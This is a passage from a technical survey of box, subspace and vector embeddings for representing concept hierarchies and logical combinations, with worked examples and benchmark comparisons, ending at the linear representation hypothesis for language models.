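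With boxes, evidence can lower a probability, which was impossible with cones. For example, if an animal has a 10% chance of being a dog, learning that it is a cat reduces that chance to zero. Vilnis and colleagues proved that the correlation between two boxes can take any value from −1 to 1. It is −1 when the boxes together fill the whole space without overlapping and 1 when they coincide, and it changes continuously between these arrangements.

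For overlapping boxes A and B, P(A given B) and P(B given A) have the same numerator, so the first is larger exactly when A has the larger volume. If we draw an arrow from B to A whenever P(A given B) is larger than P(B given A), every arrow leads to a bigger box, so a chain of arrows can never return to its start. Gaussian clouds and the original penalty for order embeddings lack this guarantee.

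Boxes can also give probabilities for combinations of several concepts, including negated ones. For example, the volume for "dog but not pet" is 10 − 4 = 6. Vilnis (2021), in *Geometric Representation Learning*, demonstrates this on a small scale with boxes fitted only to the probabilities of single concepts and pairs. The probability of "deer" rose from 0.12 to 0.50 given "animal", to 0.73 given an animal that is a herbivore and not white, and to 0.80 after also ruling out rabbits.

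A larger test used 45 million pairs of photo captions to estimate how likely one caption is to be true of a photo, given that the other is. A network computed the corners of each caption's box from its text, so it could also produce boxes for captions that were not in its training data. On these new captions, the correlation between estimated and true probabilities was 0.900 for boxes and 0.854 for probabilistic cones. The improvement was largest for small probabilities, as expected if the forced overlap between cones was the problem.

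### When the gradient vanishes

Programs fit boxes by gradient descent. They calculate how a small change in each number that defines a box would affect the loss, a measure of error, and then move every number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. But if two boxes are disjoint, their shared volume is zero and stays zero when either box moves a little. The gradient therefore doesn't show which way to move them, even if the data require them to overlap.

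Vilnis and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the shared volume of disjoint boxes with the sum of their volumes minus the volume of the smallest box that encloses both. For dog and cat, the enclosing box runs from 2 to 7 on one axis and from 1 to 7 on the other, so its volume is 30 and the result is 10 + 10 − 30 = −10. A negative volume is meaningless as a probability, but its gradient is useful because increasing this value shrinks the enclosing box and expands the other two until they meet.

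Li, Vilnis and colleagues (2019), in *Smoothing the Geometry of Probabilistic Box Embeddings*, found this method fragile and blurred the boxes' edges instead. They first made membership in a box fall off gradually with distance, following a Gaussian curve. They measured the overlap between two boxes by multiplying their memberships at each point and adding up the products. Even distant boxes then always overlap slightly. But a blurred box does not fully overlap with itself, because a point with membership one half adds only one quarter to the overlap, so P(dog given dog) comes out below 1.

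Their final version avoids this by blurring only the side lengths. It replaces max(0, x) with a smooth curve called softplus:

soft(x) = t ln(1 + e^(x/t))

The temperature *t* sets the amount of blur, and as it approaches zero, softplus approaches max(0, x). In the first dimension, the dog and cat boxes are separated by a gap of 1, so x is −1. The hard formula gives a length of 0, while softplus with a temperature of 1 gives 0.31. If the gap narrows to 0.5, the softplus length rises to 0.47, so the gradient now points towards overlap.

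In the tests reported in Vilnis's dissertation, smoothing helped when false statements outnumbered true ones, as they do in reality. Many of these tests use WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of which others. On a standard test with equal numbers of true and false statements, smoothing made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 92.0% with it and 92.2% without. Simply following chains of known links scored 88.2%. Another test used WordNet's mammals, with ten false links for every true one, and measured F1, which combines the share of accepted links that are correct with the share of correct links that the model accepts. F1 was 0.55 for the original boxes, 0.59 for order embeddings and 0.88 for smoothed boxes.

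A second experiment confirmed that disjoint boxes had been hindering training. Each box represented one of 8,545 films, and the task was to predict how likely people who liked one film were to like another. When almost all the boxes overlapped at the start of training, the rank correlation with the true probabilities was 0.877 for the original method and 0.898 for the smoothed one. When almost none overlapped, the original method's correlation fell to 0.817, while the smoothed method's was still 0.895.

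A drawback of smoothing is that every pair of boxes shares some volume, so the boxes cannot represent two concepts as completely exclusive. In the example, softplus with a temperature of 1 gives P(cat given dog) = 12%, although the cat and dog boxes do not touch.

### Gumbel boxes

Dasgupta, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Improving Local Identifiability in Probabilistic Box Embeddings* that disjoint boxes are one of several cases without a useful gradient. If the dog box ends up inside the plant box, for example, the shared volume is the whole dog box, so P(plant given dog) is 1 and remains 1 if either box moves slightly. Softplus does not help, because it changes the numerator and the denominator in the same way. Training on the fact that dogs are not plants therefore cannot separate the two boxes.

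Their solution was to treat each limit of a box as random. The limits follow Gumbel distributions, lopsided bell curves that statisticians use for extreme values such as the highest flood in a century. The larger of two independent Gumbel variables with the same spread β is another Gumbel variable, and a mirrored version of the distribution has the same property for the smaller of two. The intersection of two Gumbel boxes is therefore also a Gumbel box. If the lower limits of the two boxes are centred on *a* and *b*, the lower limit of the intersection is centred on

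β ln(e^(a/β) + e^(b/β))

This is a smooth version of max(a, b). It always depends on both numbers, so both get a gradient, whereas the ordinary maximum gives one only to the larger number. For upper limits, the corresponding formula is −β ln(e^(−a/β) + e^(−b/β)).

The average side length also has an exact formula. If *x* is the distance between the centres of the lower and upper limits, the average length is

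2β K₀(2e^(−x/(2β)))

where K₀ is a standard function known as a modified Bessel function. Because computing it can be numerically unstable, Dasgupta and colleagues used an approximation, in which γ is about 0.577:

β ln(1 + e^(x/β − 2γ))

This is the softplus curve again, shifted slightly, so the main change from the earlier method is the smooth maximum and minimum. Suppose that, in one dimension with β = 1, dog runs from 2 to 4 and plant from 0 to 10. P(plant given dog) is then 0.93, and it falls to 0.83 if the lower limit of plant moves up to 1. With hard or softplus volumes, it would be 1 in both cases. Because the probability now changes even while plant contains dog, the gradient can push the plant box off the dog box.

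In one demonstration, training was meant to reduce the overlap between two boxes that started out crossed like a plus sign. Softplus boxes became thin but stayed crossed, while Gumbel boxes did not get stuck this way. A more systematic test used trees. Any tree fits into one dimension, because each branch can be an interval inside its parent's interval. Errors in one dimension therefore come from training rather than from the format, as with the search engines in the previous section. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a perfect score was 1. On a tree of 40 items in one dimension, softplus boxes scored 0.691 and Gumbel boxes 0.971. On a random tree of 3,000 items, they scored only 0.015 and 0.058, and a second dimension raised the scores to 0.084 and 0.270.

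Chheda, Goyal and colleagues (2021) released these methods as a software library in *Box Embeddings*. *Probabilistic Box Embeddings for Uncertain Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2021) describes a Gumbel box as a distribution over boxes, for which strict containment is not well defined. *Word2Box* (2021) treats it as a fuzzy set, to which points belong by degrees. Under both descriptions, a Gumbel box is no longer a single region.

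### Learning a hierarchy from its direct links

If containment is useful, a model that has learned that poodles are dogs and dogs are mammals should also infer that poodles are mammals, without having seen that link. Patel, Dasgupta and colleagues (2020), in *Representing Joint Hierarchies with Box Embeddings*, tested this on 82,114 nouns from WordNet. They trained models on the direct links plus varying shares of the implied ones, then tested them on held-out implied links. Each model used ten numbers per noun, so points had ten dimensions and boxes had five. The columns show F1 in percent for each share of implied links in the training data.

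| Model | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order embeddings | 43.0 | 69.7 | 79.4 | 84.1 |
| Points in hyperbolic space | 28.9 | 71.4 | 82.0 | 85.3 |
| Cones in hyperbolic space | 32.2 | 85.9 | 91.0 | 94.4 |
| Softplus boxes | 45.4 | 72.6 | 81.5 | 89.2 |
| Softplus boxes with a size penalty | 60.2 | 90.0 | 92.7 | 94.7 |

Boxes with a size penalty did best in every column, but their lead over hyperbolic cones shrank from 28 points to 0.3 as the training data included more of the implied links. Much of the lead came from the penalty. Without it, boxes fell behind the cones as soon as training included some implied links. The penalty discourages boxes from growing beyond a set volume, which conditional probabilities can't do because they are ratios of volumes and do not fix the overall scale. When Dasgupta and colleagues repeated the test with only direct links, Gumbel boxes reached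 51.2% without the penalty and 62.6% with it.

Even the best of these scores is far from perfect. Containment guarantees the implied links only when the direct links hold exactly, and training satisfies the direct links only approximately. Small errors can then add up along a chain. For example, suppose A is the interval from 0 to 10, B from 1 to 101, and C from 10 to 200. Then 90% of A lies in B and 91% of B lies in C, but A and C share only the point 10.

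Patel and colleagues also used containment to combine two kinds of relation. They gave each noun one box for the things it names and another for the things that have it as a part. If the box for "man" lies inside "person", and "person" lies inside "things with an eye", then men have eyes. Boxes had no advantage over order embeddings on such combined statements, scoring 68.1% against 68.5%.

### Which graphs boxes can represent

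In 2021 Boratko and colleagues proved that boxes can represent any directed acyclic graph, which is a set of items joined by arrows where following the arrows never leads back to the start. They took "A is a kind of B" to mean that P(B given A) exceeds some fixed threshold.

The proof builds on a 1969 result by Fred Roberts. For any list of linked pairs among *n* items, there are boxes in at most *n*/2 dimensions that overlap exactly when their items are linked. The overlaps show which items are linked, but not the direction of each link. Boratko and colleagues added one more dimension, in which every box starts at 0 and narrower concepts get much shorter sides. For example, suppose the boxes for dog and mammal each cover half of the other, and the threshold is 0.25. If mammal runs from 0 to 1 in the extra dimension and dog from 0 to 0.25, then P(mammal given dog) remains 0.5 and P(dog given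 mammal) falls to 0.125, so only the first exceeds the threshold.

In this construction, half of the dog box lies outside the mammal box, so dogs are not inside mammals. The theorem could not rely on strict containment, because a box inside a second box is also inside any box that contains the second, while links in a graph need not carry over in this way. If Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Carl's, for example, Ann is not Carl's parent. The threshold can also be extremely small. The construction uses about (Δ + 2) ln(n) dimensions for n items, where Δ is the largest number of links at any one item. For 1,000 items with at most five links each, that is 49 dimensions, and in the version of the proof that bounds numerical precision, the threshold is below 10⁻¹⁶⁰.

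Strict containment between boxes can represent any transitive hierarchy, meaning one where, for example, if dogs fall under mammals and mammals fall under animals, then dogs fall under animals. One way to do this is to give each concept its own dimension. In that dimension, the boxes for the concept and everything under it run from 0 to 1, and all other boxes run from 0 to 2. A box then lies inside the "mammal" box exactly when its concept falls under mammals. This arrangement needs as many dimensions as there are concepts, and it cannot represent exclusion because all of its boxes overlap.

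Boratko and colleagues tested what training achieves in practice by fitting vectors, hyperbolic points, cones and boxes to 508 artificial graphs of 8,192 items each and to several real ones, including WordNet's 4,017 animals. They tuned each method extensively and gave it 8, 32 or 128 numbers per item. They measured how well each model could reproduce the links it had been trained on, and did not test whether it could predict new ones.

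With 8 numbers per item, Gumbel boxes had the highest average F1 on everything except the plain trees, where hyperbolic models did best. Vectors did much worse, even though all the vector models here could represent the direction of a link, for example with separate "in" and "out" vectors. But as the number of parameters increased, vectors improved faster than the older geometric models, and the advantage of a special geometry shrank or disappeared. This matters for the wider dispute because the vectors inside language models have thousands of numbers, far more than the sizes at which boxes had a clear lead.

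Boratko and colleagues responded with boxes that learn a temperature for each item and dimension. Training could then begin with blurred boxes, which are easier to move, and sharpen them later. These boxes did better than every other geometric model at the larger sizes and were competitive with vectors. The temperatures double the storage per dimension, so 8 numbers per item allow only two dimensions instead of four. At that size, ordinary Gumbel boxes did better. When the number of dimensions was equal, learned temperatures always helped.

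### Unions, complements and the choice of axes

The intersection of two boxes is always a box or empty, but their union usually isn't a box. The smallest box containing both the dog and cat boxes has a volume of 30, while the two together occupy only 20, so a third of the box for "cat or dog" would be neither.

Complements are a problem too. The part of the animal box outside the pet box has a volume of 75, but it surrounds the pet box on three sides, so it is not itself a box. The largest single box that fits there is the strip above the pet box, from 0 to 10 by 5 to 10, with a volume of 50. One can still calculate the probability of "not a pet" by subtraction, but cannot store "not a pet" as a box and test whether another concept lies inside it. Vilnis notes that the best box inside a complement can be an arbitrarily poor substitute for it, and that the worst case is the complement of a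 large box near the centre of the space.

Boxes cannot represent some combinations of overlaps in any number of dimensions. For example, a collection might contain only flags with exactly two of the colours red, white and blue, so that each pair of colours appears together on some flag but no flag has all three. Vilnis proved that boxes cannot represent this. If three boxes overlap in pairs, then in every dimension the highest of their lower limits is below the lowest of their upper limits, so all three share a region. Allowing each concept a union of several boxes solves the problem, but it gives up convexity and makes training harder.

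Half-spaces can represent the flags in two dimensions. The three sides of a triangle, extended into lines, each bound a half-plane that lies outside the triangle, and each colour can be one of these half-planes. Any two of them overlap, but no point lies in all three. Boxes are therefore not strictly more expressive than directions with thresholds, even though a box is an intersection of half-spaces.

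Boxes also depend on the axes, since their sides must be parallel to them. Rotating the whole space leaves every distance and dot product unchanged, but it can tilt a box so that it no longer counts as one. For example, a strip 10 long and 1 wide has an area of 10, but if it is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest box around it has an area of 60.5. Depending on the axes does little harm when designing an embedding, because training can arrange the concepts to suit them. However, anyone looking for boxes in an existing network would first have to know which axes to use.

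### Rules that hold exactly

Some applications need more than approximate containment. A knowledge base combines general rules, such as "every dog is an animal", with facts about individuals, such as "Rex is a dog". An embedding can help guess missing facts but is of little use if it violates the rules. *Faithful Embeddings for EL++ Knowledge Bases* (2022) fitted boxes to such rules by gradient descent with softplus volumes. Without false examples in training, the boxes overlapped heavily. A box with a fixed volume could also become extremely thin.

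Lourenço, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *BoxLitE*, turned the rules into constraints. In every dimension, "every dog is an animal" becomes two inequalities:

l(animal) ≤ l(dog) and u(dog) ≤ u(animal)

Both are linear in the limits of the boxes, so the allowed arrangements form a convex set. The facts go into a loss, also convex, that measures how far each individual's point is from the boxes it should be in. In a convex problem, any solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall. The solver minimises the loss over arrangements that satisfy all the rules, so the rules hold exactly even when the facts hold only approximately.

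The method works only for a restricted logic called DL-Lite^H. Rules in this logic can state that one concept or relation falls under another, that two concepts exclude each other, or that everything of one kind stands in some relation, as in "every owner owns something". They cannot have an "and" in the condition, as in "everything that is both a dog and a pet is a house dog", though the logic EL++ allows this. For that rule to hold, the lower limit of the intersection must be at least that of "house dog". This is true if either "dog" or "pet" has a high enough lower limit, and that "or" makes the set of allowed arrangements non-convex.

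Exclusion requires a replacement for the complement. Suppose all individuals lie between −s and s in each dimension. If a concept's box runs from l to u, Lourenço and colleagues define its complement box as running from −s − l to s − u, apart from a small safety margin. For example, if s is 4 and dog runs from −4 to −1, "not a dog" runs from 0 to 5. Taking the complement twice gives back the original box, and if dogs lie inside animals, then "not an animal" lies inside "not a dog", as logic requires. But a point at −0.5 is in neither box, so it remains unknown whether that individual is a dog. To keep every concept apart from its complement, the method reserves one dimension for each concept, in which the midpoint of its box must be at or below −s/2.

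Lourenço and colleagues proved that every consistent knowledge base in this logic has a faithful box embedding, one that satisfies everything the knowledge base implies and nothing that conflicts with it. For the rules alone, their construction needs one dimension per concept and three per relation, so 1,000 concepts and 10 relations take 1,030 dimensions. Satisfying facts about 10,000 individuals as well raises the number to 101,220.

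## Boxes, vectors and subspaces compared on tasks, 2021 to 2026

Most of the tests described so far measured how well a format reproduces a hierarchy. From 2021, researchers also trained boxes for everyday tasks, such as judging whether two words are similar or finding films, and compared them with vectors. These comparisons can mislead if the boxes have more parameters or different training data, or if the vectors have to use a symmetric score for a relation that has a direction.

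### Words as boxes

*Word2Box* learns boxes from ordinary text, much as Mikolov and colleagues learned vectors. It processes the text in windows, each made up of a central word and its neighbours. Every word has two Gumbel boxes, one for when it is the central word and one for when it is a neighbour. A window's score is the volume of the region common to the central word's box and all the neighbours' boxes. Training makes this score higher for real windows than for windows with a random word at the centre.

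The comparison with word2vec, the program from Mikolov's team, was careful. Both models were trained on the same 0.9 billion words of web text, and a 64-dimensional box has as many parameters as a 128-dimensional vector. The researchers trained at least 60 versions of each model with randomly chosen settings. However, they selected the versions to report by their scores on the same similarity tests used for the comparison, which inflates the scores of both methods.

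The similarity tests measure how well a model's scores for pairs of words correlate with human ratings. Boxes did better than vectors on 11 of 13 test sets and slightly worse on the other two. On a set of rare words, the correlation was 45.1% for boxes and 40.3% for vectors. On the widely used SimLex-999, it was 38.2% for boxes and 37.3% for vectors. *Word2Box* attributes the advantage on rare words to the flexibility of boxes, which can keep many rare words apart while letting each overlap the same common word. But the largest gain, from 32.0% with vectors to 48.0% with boxes, came on VERB-143, the set whose words are most common. The vectors' symmetric score was not a disadvantage in any of these tests, because similarity is symmetric.

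Another test used queries that combine two words. It had 52 unions, such as "dog or tree", where the expected answer is "bark", and 52 differences made from the same triples, such as "bark" without "dog", where the expected answer is "tree". It also had 20 intersections, such as "fruit and yellow" for "banana". Boxes have built-in operations for these queries but vectors don't, so the researchers tried six substitutes, including adding the vectors, subtracting them and taking the larger of two scores. Boxes ranked the expected word higher than vectors did in at least 90% of the intersections, whichever substitute the vectors used. Across the substitutes, the figure ranged from 80% to 98% for unions and from 65% to 92% for differences. The 65% was against subtraction, the most natural substitute for a difference.

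These percentages show only which model ranked the expected word higher. Boxes would score better on a query if they ranked "banana" 4,000th and vectors ranked it 5,000th. The queries also test association more than logic: "car and sea" is supposed to give "boat", but a boat is not a car. The boxes represent sets of text windows, so their overlap reflects shared contexts. Some of the results are still impressive. Removing "river" from "bank" gave "barclays", "hsbc" and "banking", and removing "finance" gave "tributary", "downstream" and the names of rivers, along with the less fitting "sandwich".

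### Comedies that are not romances

Dasgupta, McCallum and colleagues (2023), in *Answering Compositional Queries with Set-Theoretic Embeddings*, tested vectors and boxes on queries whose answers can be checked, such as British comedies that are not romances. They trained both on tags that users of the film site MovieLens had given to 19,545 films, and took the correct genres from the database Wikidata. Training used only single tags, so answers to combined queries had to come from what the models had learned about each tag. The vectors had 100 dimensions and the boxes 50, so both had the same number of parameters.

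The box method scores a film by the share of its box that lies in the query's region. For "but not", it subtracts volumes, as in the earlier example of dogs that are not pets. Dasgupta and colleagues tried two methods for vectors. One adds or subtracts the genre vectors, then compares the result with the film's vector. The other treats each score as a probability, multiplying the scores for "and" and using one minus the score for "not".

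The table gives the percentage of queries for which the top film was correct.

| Method | A | A and B | A but not B | A, B and C | A and B but not C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up the users' tags | 34.6 | 24.8 | 44.1 | 12.2 | 33.1 |
| Vectors, multiplying scores | 36.8 | 24.1 | 15.3 | 15.4 | 11.6 |
| Vectors, adding or subtracting | 36.8 | 19.4 | 33.0 | 10.9 | 20.1 |
| Boxes | 36.8 | 32.9 | 48.4 | 20.7 | 36.1 |

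Boxes and vectors tied on single genres, but boxes did better on every combination of genres. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that a few clear examples are enough for a single genre, while combining genres requires knowing where each one ends.

Multiplying scores also assumes that genres are independent. Suppose every film noir is a crime film, and a model gives some film a probability of 0.5 for each genre. Multiplication gives 0.25 for both "noir and crime" and "noir but not crime", but the correct values are 0.5 and 0. Boxes can produce the correct values if the noir box lies inside the crime box, half of the film's box lies inside the noir box, and the other half lies outside the crime box.

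The vector methods did surprisingly badly on "A but not B" queries, where even looking up the raw tags worked better. In a typical query of this kind, about 79% of the films in genre A satisfy the whole query. If these genres are typical, a system that ignored "but not B" should lose only about a fifth of its precision, but multiplying scores lost more than half. Part of the gap between vectors and boxes may come from the loss and the rule for combining scores. The best vector model used a margin loss, which pushes the scores of correct tags above those of incorrect ones but does not turn them into probabilities, so subtracting a score from one has no clear meaning. The boxes' loss trained their scores as probabilities.

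In a follow-up, *A Geometric Approach to Personalized Recommendation with Set-Theoretic Constraints Using Box Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Boratko and McCallum (2025) compared boxes with stronger vector models on searches for films, songs and restaurants that suited both the query and a particular user. They also tried giving each attribute its own threshold and filtering out items that fell short, which for vectors amounts to one half-space per attribute. Boxes still did better, by up to 30% overall. When the researchers applied multiplication and filtering to the boxes too, intersecting the boxes directly worked best, so the way of combining concepts matters even when the embeddings stay the same. As with LIMIT, suitable vectors may exist even though training didn't find them.

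### Boxes for prompts

Prompts also form hierarchies. Anything that satisfies "write a romantic adventure story" also satisfies "write a romantic story", so Bhuiya, Dasgupta and colleagues (*PROMPT2BOX*, 2026) trained a model to put the first prompt's box inside the second's. They wanted to learn which kinds of prompts language models handle badly, and whether a prompt is difficult because of its topic or because it imposes many constraints.

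Their box and vector models both start from MPNet, a small pretrained language model that turns text into a vector. The box model adds two small networks that compute the centre and widths of a box, which increases the parameter count by about 2%. Both models train on the same 203,138 examples, which include pairs of prompts and responses, pairs of sentences in which one implies the other, and prompts that GPT-4.1 rewrote in increasingly general forms.

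However, the training signal differs. The standard vector model learns only that two prompts should be similar if one entails the other, not which is more specific, so beating it on entailment is a weak result. Bhuiya and colleagues also included two models with asymmetric scores, one that uses points in hyperbolic space and one that multiplies the cosine of two vectors by the difference in their sizes.

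The table shows three tests. In FollowBench, the model must find a more constrained version of a prompt among many others. SURI tests whether the model can pick the correct entailment from a small set of held-out prompts. STS-B measures the correlation with human ratings of how similar two sentences are.

| Model | FollowBench | SURI | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 0.640 | 0.725 | 0.835 |
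| Vectors, no entailment data | 0.627 | 0.539 | 0.704 |
| Hyperbolic points | 0.659 | 0.978 | 0.820 |
| Cosine times difference in size | 0.012 | 0.950 | 0.757 |
| Boxes | 0.738 | 0.868 | 0.760 |
| Boxes, no entailment data | 0.687 | 0.640 | 0.727 |

Boxes beat ordinary vectors on both entailment tests, but on SURI they lost clearly to both asymmetric models. Bhuiya and colleagues explain that SURI requires only choosing from a small set, whereas FollowBench depends on how the whole space is organised. The model that uses differences in vector size failed almost completely on FollowBench, perhaps because a very large vector can outrank the relevant ones. Boxes also beat vectors on FollowBench when neither was trained on entailment data, so the box format probably accounts for some of their advantage.

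Training data also mattered in a test that predicted how well 17 language models would respond to a prompt from their scores on the five nearest prompts. The paper's results for each model average to an error of 1.55 for boxes and 1.61 for standard vectors, although its summary gives 1.53 for boxes. Vectors trained without the entailment data had an error of 1.56, which removes most of the boxes' lead. Treating entailment as similarity seems to have made the vectors worse at this task.

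The researchers also arranged prompts in trees, from general to specific. The trees made from boxes matched a language model's judgments of which of two prompts was more specific 68% of the time, and those made from vectors 53%, where chance is 50%. But the two kinds of tree also used different rules for merging groups, which may explain some or all of the difference.

The added networks can only output boxes, and training adjusts MPNet to work with them, so none of these results shows that language models contain boxes.

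### Subspaces as concepts

Subspaces are a third option, between a single direction and a box. A subspace consists of all the weighted sums of some set of vectors. One vector gives a line through the origin, and two vectors that point along different lines give a plane. The representation is still linear, but a broad concept can have many directions. In a space with four axes, for example, dogs could be the first axis, cats the second, and animals the three-dimensional subspace spanned by the first three axes. Dogs and cats both lie inside animals and share only the origin, which represents the empty concept.

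The logical operations are:

- And: the intersection of two subspaces, which contains every vector that lies in both.
- Or: their span, which contains every sum of a vector from one and a vector from the other.
- Not: the orthogonal complement, which contains every vector at right angles to the whole subspace.

Each operation on subspaces gives another subspace, so a model can store "not a dog" in the same format as "dog", which is impossible with boxes. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann developed this system in 1936 as a logic for quantum mechanics.

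*Subspace Representations for Soft Set Operations and Sentence Similarities* (Ishibashi, Yokoi and colleagues, 2022) represents a set of words by the span of their existing vectors, without further training. It measures another word's membership in the set by the cosine of the smallest angle between that word's vector and the subspace. This method did better than operations on individual vectors at judging sentence similarity and at finding words that belong to a set. The comparison is fair in that both methods can use the same pretrained vectors. But the subspace's dimension grows with almost every word added. In 300 dimensions, 300 linearly independent word vectors span the whole space, so every word counts as a member.

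### Three lines in a plane

*Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains that "and" works the same way for subspaces as for ordinary sets, but "or" and "not" work very differently. With sets, everything is either a dog or not a dog. But if the horizontal axis of a plane represents dogs, the vertical axis represents "not a dog", and a vector on the diagonal belongs to neither.

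Three lines through the origin show the difference for "or". Let A be the horizontal axis, B the vertical axis and C the diagonal between them.

1. The span of B and C is the whole plane, because every point in the plane is a sum of a vector from B and a vector from C.
2. "A and (B or C)" is therefore the intersection of A with the whole plane, which is A.
3. A and B meet only at the origin, and so do A and C.
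4. "(A and B) or (A and C)" is therefore only the origin.

With ordinary sets, the two expressions always give the same result, a rule called the distributive law. For example, a pet that is a dog or a cat is either a pet dog or a pet cat. *Compatible Quantum Theory* (2014) notes that the subspace operations satisfy all but one of the laws of logic, and *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (2014) names the distributive law as one that fails. It fails because the span adds everything between B and C. If B is dogs and C is cats, "dog or cat" can include a concept A that overlaps with neither.

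The law does hold if every concept is built from the same perpendicular axes, as in the example with dogs, cats and animals. Each concept is then in effect a set of axes, so the operations work as they do for sets. But a space of *d* dimensions then has room for only *d* mutually exclusive concepts.

### Training subspaces

Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026), in *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, first posted in August 2025, found a way to learn subspaces by gradient descent. They represent each subspace by its projection matrix P, which moves any vector to the nearest point in the subspace. The trace of P, the sum of the numbers on its diagonal, equals the number of dimensions of the subspace. The degree to which A lies inside B is

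inclusion(A in B) = trace(P_A P_B) / trace(P_A)

The inclusion score of the dog line in the three-dimensional animal subspace is 1/1 = 1, while the score of the animal subspace in the dog line is 1/3. The score is therefore asymmetric, like the conditional probability for boxes.

Because the number of dimensions is a whole number, it cannot change gradually during training. Moreira and colleagues therefore let each direction count only partly. They start from a matrix X whose columns span the subspace and compute

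P = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. This gives a direction of strength σ the weight σ²/(σ² + λ). With λ at 0.2, a direction of strength 1 has a weight of 0.83 and one of strength 0.1 has a weight of 0.05, so training can add or remove directions by changing their strength. The cost resembles that of the first blurred boxes. A concept with a single direction of strength 1 is only 83% included in itself.

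They also replace the exact operations with simpler formulas, P_A P_B for "and" and P_A + P_B − P_A P_B for "or". For the three lines with λ at zero, these formulas give the same matrix for both expressions, with a trace of 0.5, while the exact operations give traces of 1 and 0. The trained model therefore does not follow quantum logic exactly either, and Moreira and colleagues describe its logic as approximate.

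The trace of P_A P_B is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices, so it is a dot product between two lists of *d*² numbers. For a line through the unit vector (u₁, u₂), the list contains u₁², u₂² and u₁u₂ twice, much as the shirts in the earlier example had x² as an extra coordinate. A subspace of the original space is therefore also a single vector in a larger space, and standard vector search software can handle it.

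### How well subspaces did

Moreira and colleagues tested their method on predicting implied links in WordNet, the same kind of task that Patel and colleagues had used for boxes. They did not include boxes, but both papers report identical scores for order embeddings, so their results appear comparable. The table gives F1 in percent for each share of implied links included in training, with Patel and colleagues' result for boxes in the first row. Shadow cones are a later method related to the cones in hyperbolic space.

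| Model | Numbers per noun | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes with a size penalty | 10 | 60.2 | 90.0 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| Shadow cones | 10 | 52.2 | 89.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| Subspaces, 64 dimensions | 4,096 | 49.0 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Subspaces, 128 dimensions | 16,384 | 53.4 | 94.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |

Subspaces scored best with 10% and 25% of the implied links, boxes with none, and shadow cones with half. But each subspace has hundreds of times as many numbers as a box or cone. The researchers could compress the trained subspaces by up to four times with little loss, but the subspaces were still much larger. The test therefore cannot show that subspaces are a better format at equal size.

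Results were closer on SNLI, a dataset for testing whether one sentence implies another. The vector, box and subspace models all used the same version of MPNet and the same training sentences, and their best accuracies were 91.7%, 91.7% and 91.9%. The vector model had an asymmetric score here, because a small network took both sentences in order as input and classified the pair. MPNet adapted about equally well to all three formats, so success with one of them is weak evidence of how it represented sentences before this training.

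Larger differences appeared when Moreira and colleagues combined sentences. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write scenes such as "Two children are sitting on a red picnic blanket, eating sandwiches", each with two true statements about the scene and one false one. From 150 scenes they made 600 test pairs, half with "and" and half with "and not". None of the models had trained on such combinations. The researchers measured how often a model scored a true combination higher than a false one, so guessing would score 50%.

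| Best model of each kind, using MPNet | "And" | "And not" |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | 90.2% | 68.7% |
| Boxes | 91.5% | no score |
| Subspaces | 96.6% | 95.8% |

Boxes have no score for "and not" because the complement of a box is not a box. However, the test requires only a number for each combination, and subtracting volumes would have given one, as it did for films.

The vector model had a different disadvantage. The researchers averaged the vectors of two statements for "and", subtracted one from the other for "and not", and gave the result to a network trained only on vectors of whole sentences. They could instead have run the network on each statement separately and combined the answers. They had already removed every example in which a baseline misclassified either statement, so any baseline used for that filtering would then have got all the remaining combinations right. The low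 score for "and not" therefore shows that subtraction is a poor way to represent a negated query as one vector, although the statements' vectors held enough information to answer it.

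## The hypothesis that language models store concepts as directions, from 2022

Boxes and subspaces are formats that people designed, whereas most researchers who look inside an ordinary language model assume that training has settled on directions. This assumption took its current form in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues called a representation linear if every feature, their word for a concept, has its own direction and the activation is a weighted sum of them:

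h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃ + …

Here wᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, and xᵢ measures how strongly that feature is present. Only this final step has to be linear. Whether a text is sarcastic is surely a complicated function of its words, but once the network has computed the answer, it can store it by adding a multiple of one vector. Elhage and colleagues accepted that a network could store concepts in other ways, but expected this to be inefficient because later layers would need several steps to retrieve them.

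In 2024 Lewis Smith distinguished a strong form of this claim, which covers all features, from a weak form, which covers only some. Lee and colleagues adopt the distinction in their survey. A single counterexample would refute the strong form, and there are now several candidates, such as the circle on which some models place the days of the week. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any apparent counterexample might be a feature it doesn't cover. It also predicts little, since finding a direction for gender does not show that sarcasm has one, or that the next model will have the same direction for gender. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify the model, layer, concept and data.

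### Three senses of "linear" and one inner product

The most developed theory of linear representation starts from the last step of a language model, which turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token. The model has a second vector for every token, called its unembedding. If λ(x) is the final activation for a text *x* and γ(y) is the unembedding of a token *y*, the probability that *y* comes next is proportional to

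exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Scaling these values so that they add up to 1 is called softmax. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, used this formula to connect three things people mean when they call a concept linear:

- Subspace: the offsets between paired words, such as γ(queen) − γ(king) and γ(woman) − γ(man), all point the same way.
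- Measurement: a linear probe can read the concept from the activation.
- Intervention: adding some vector to the activation changes this concept and leaves the others alone.

The second follows from the first. If the next word is either "king" or "queen", dividing one probability by the other and taking the logarithm gives

ln(P(queen) / P(king)) = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a dot product with the gender direction, so a direction shared by pairs of words is also a probe for the activation. The same probe works for "woman" and "man", up to a positive factor.

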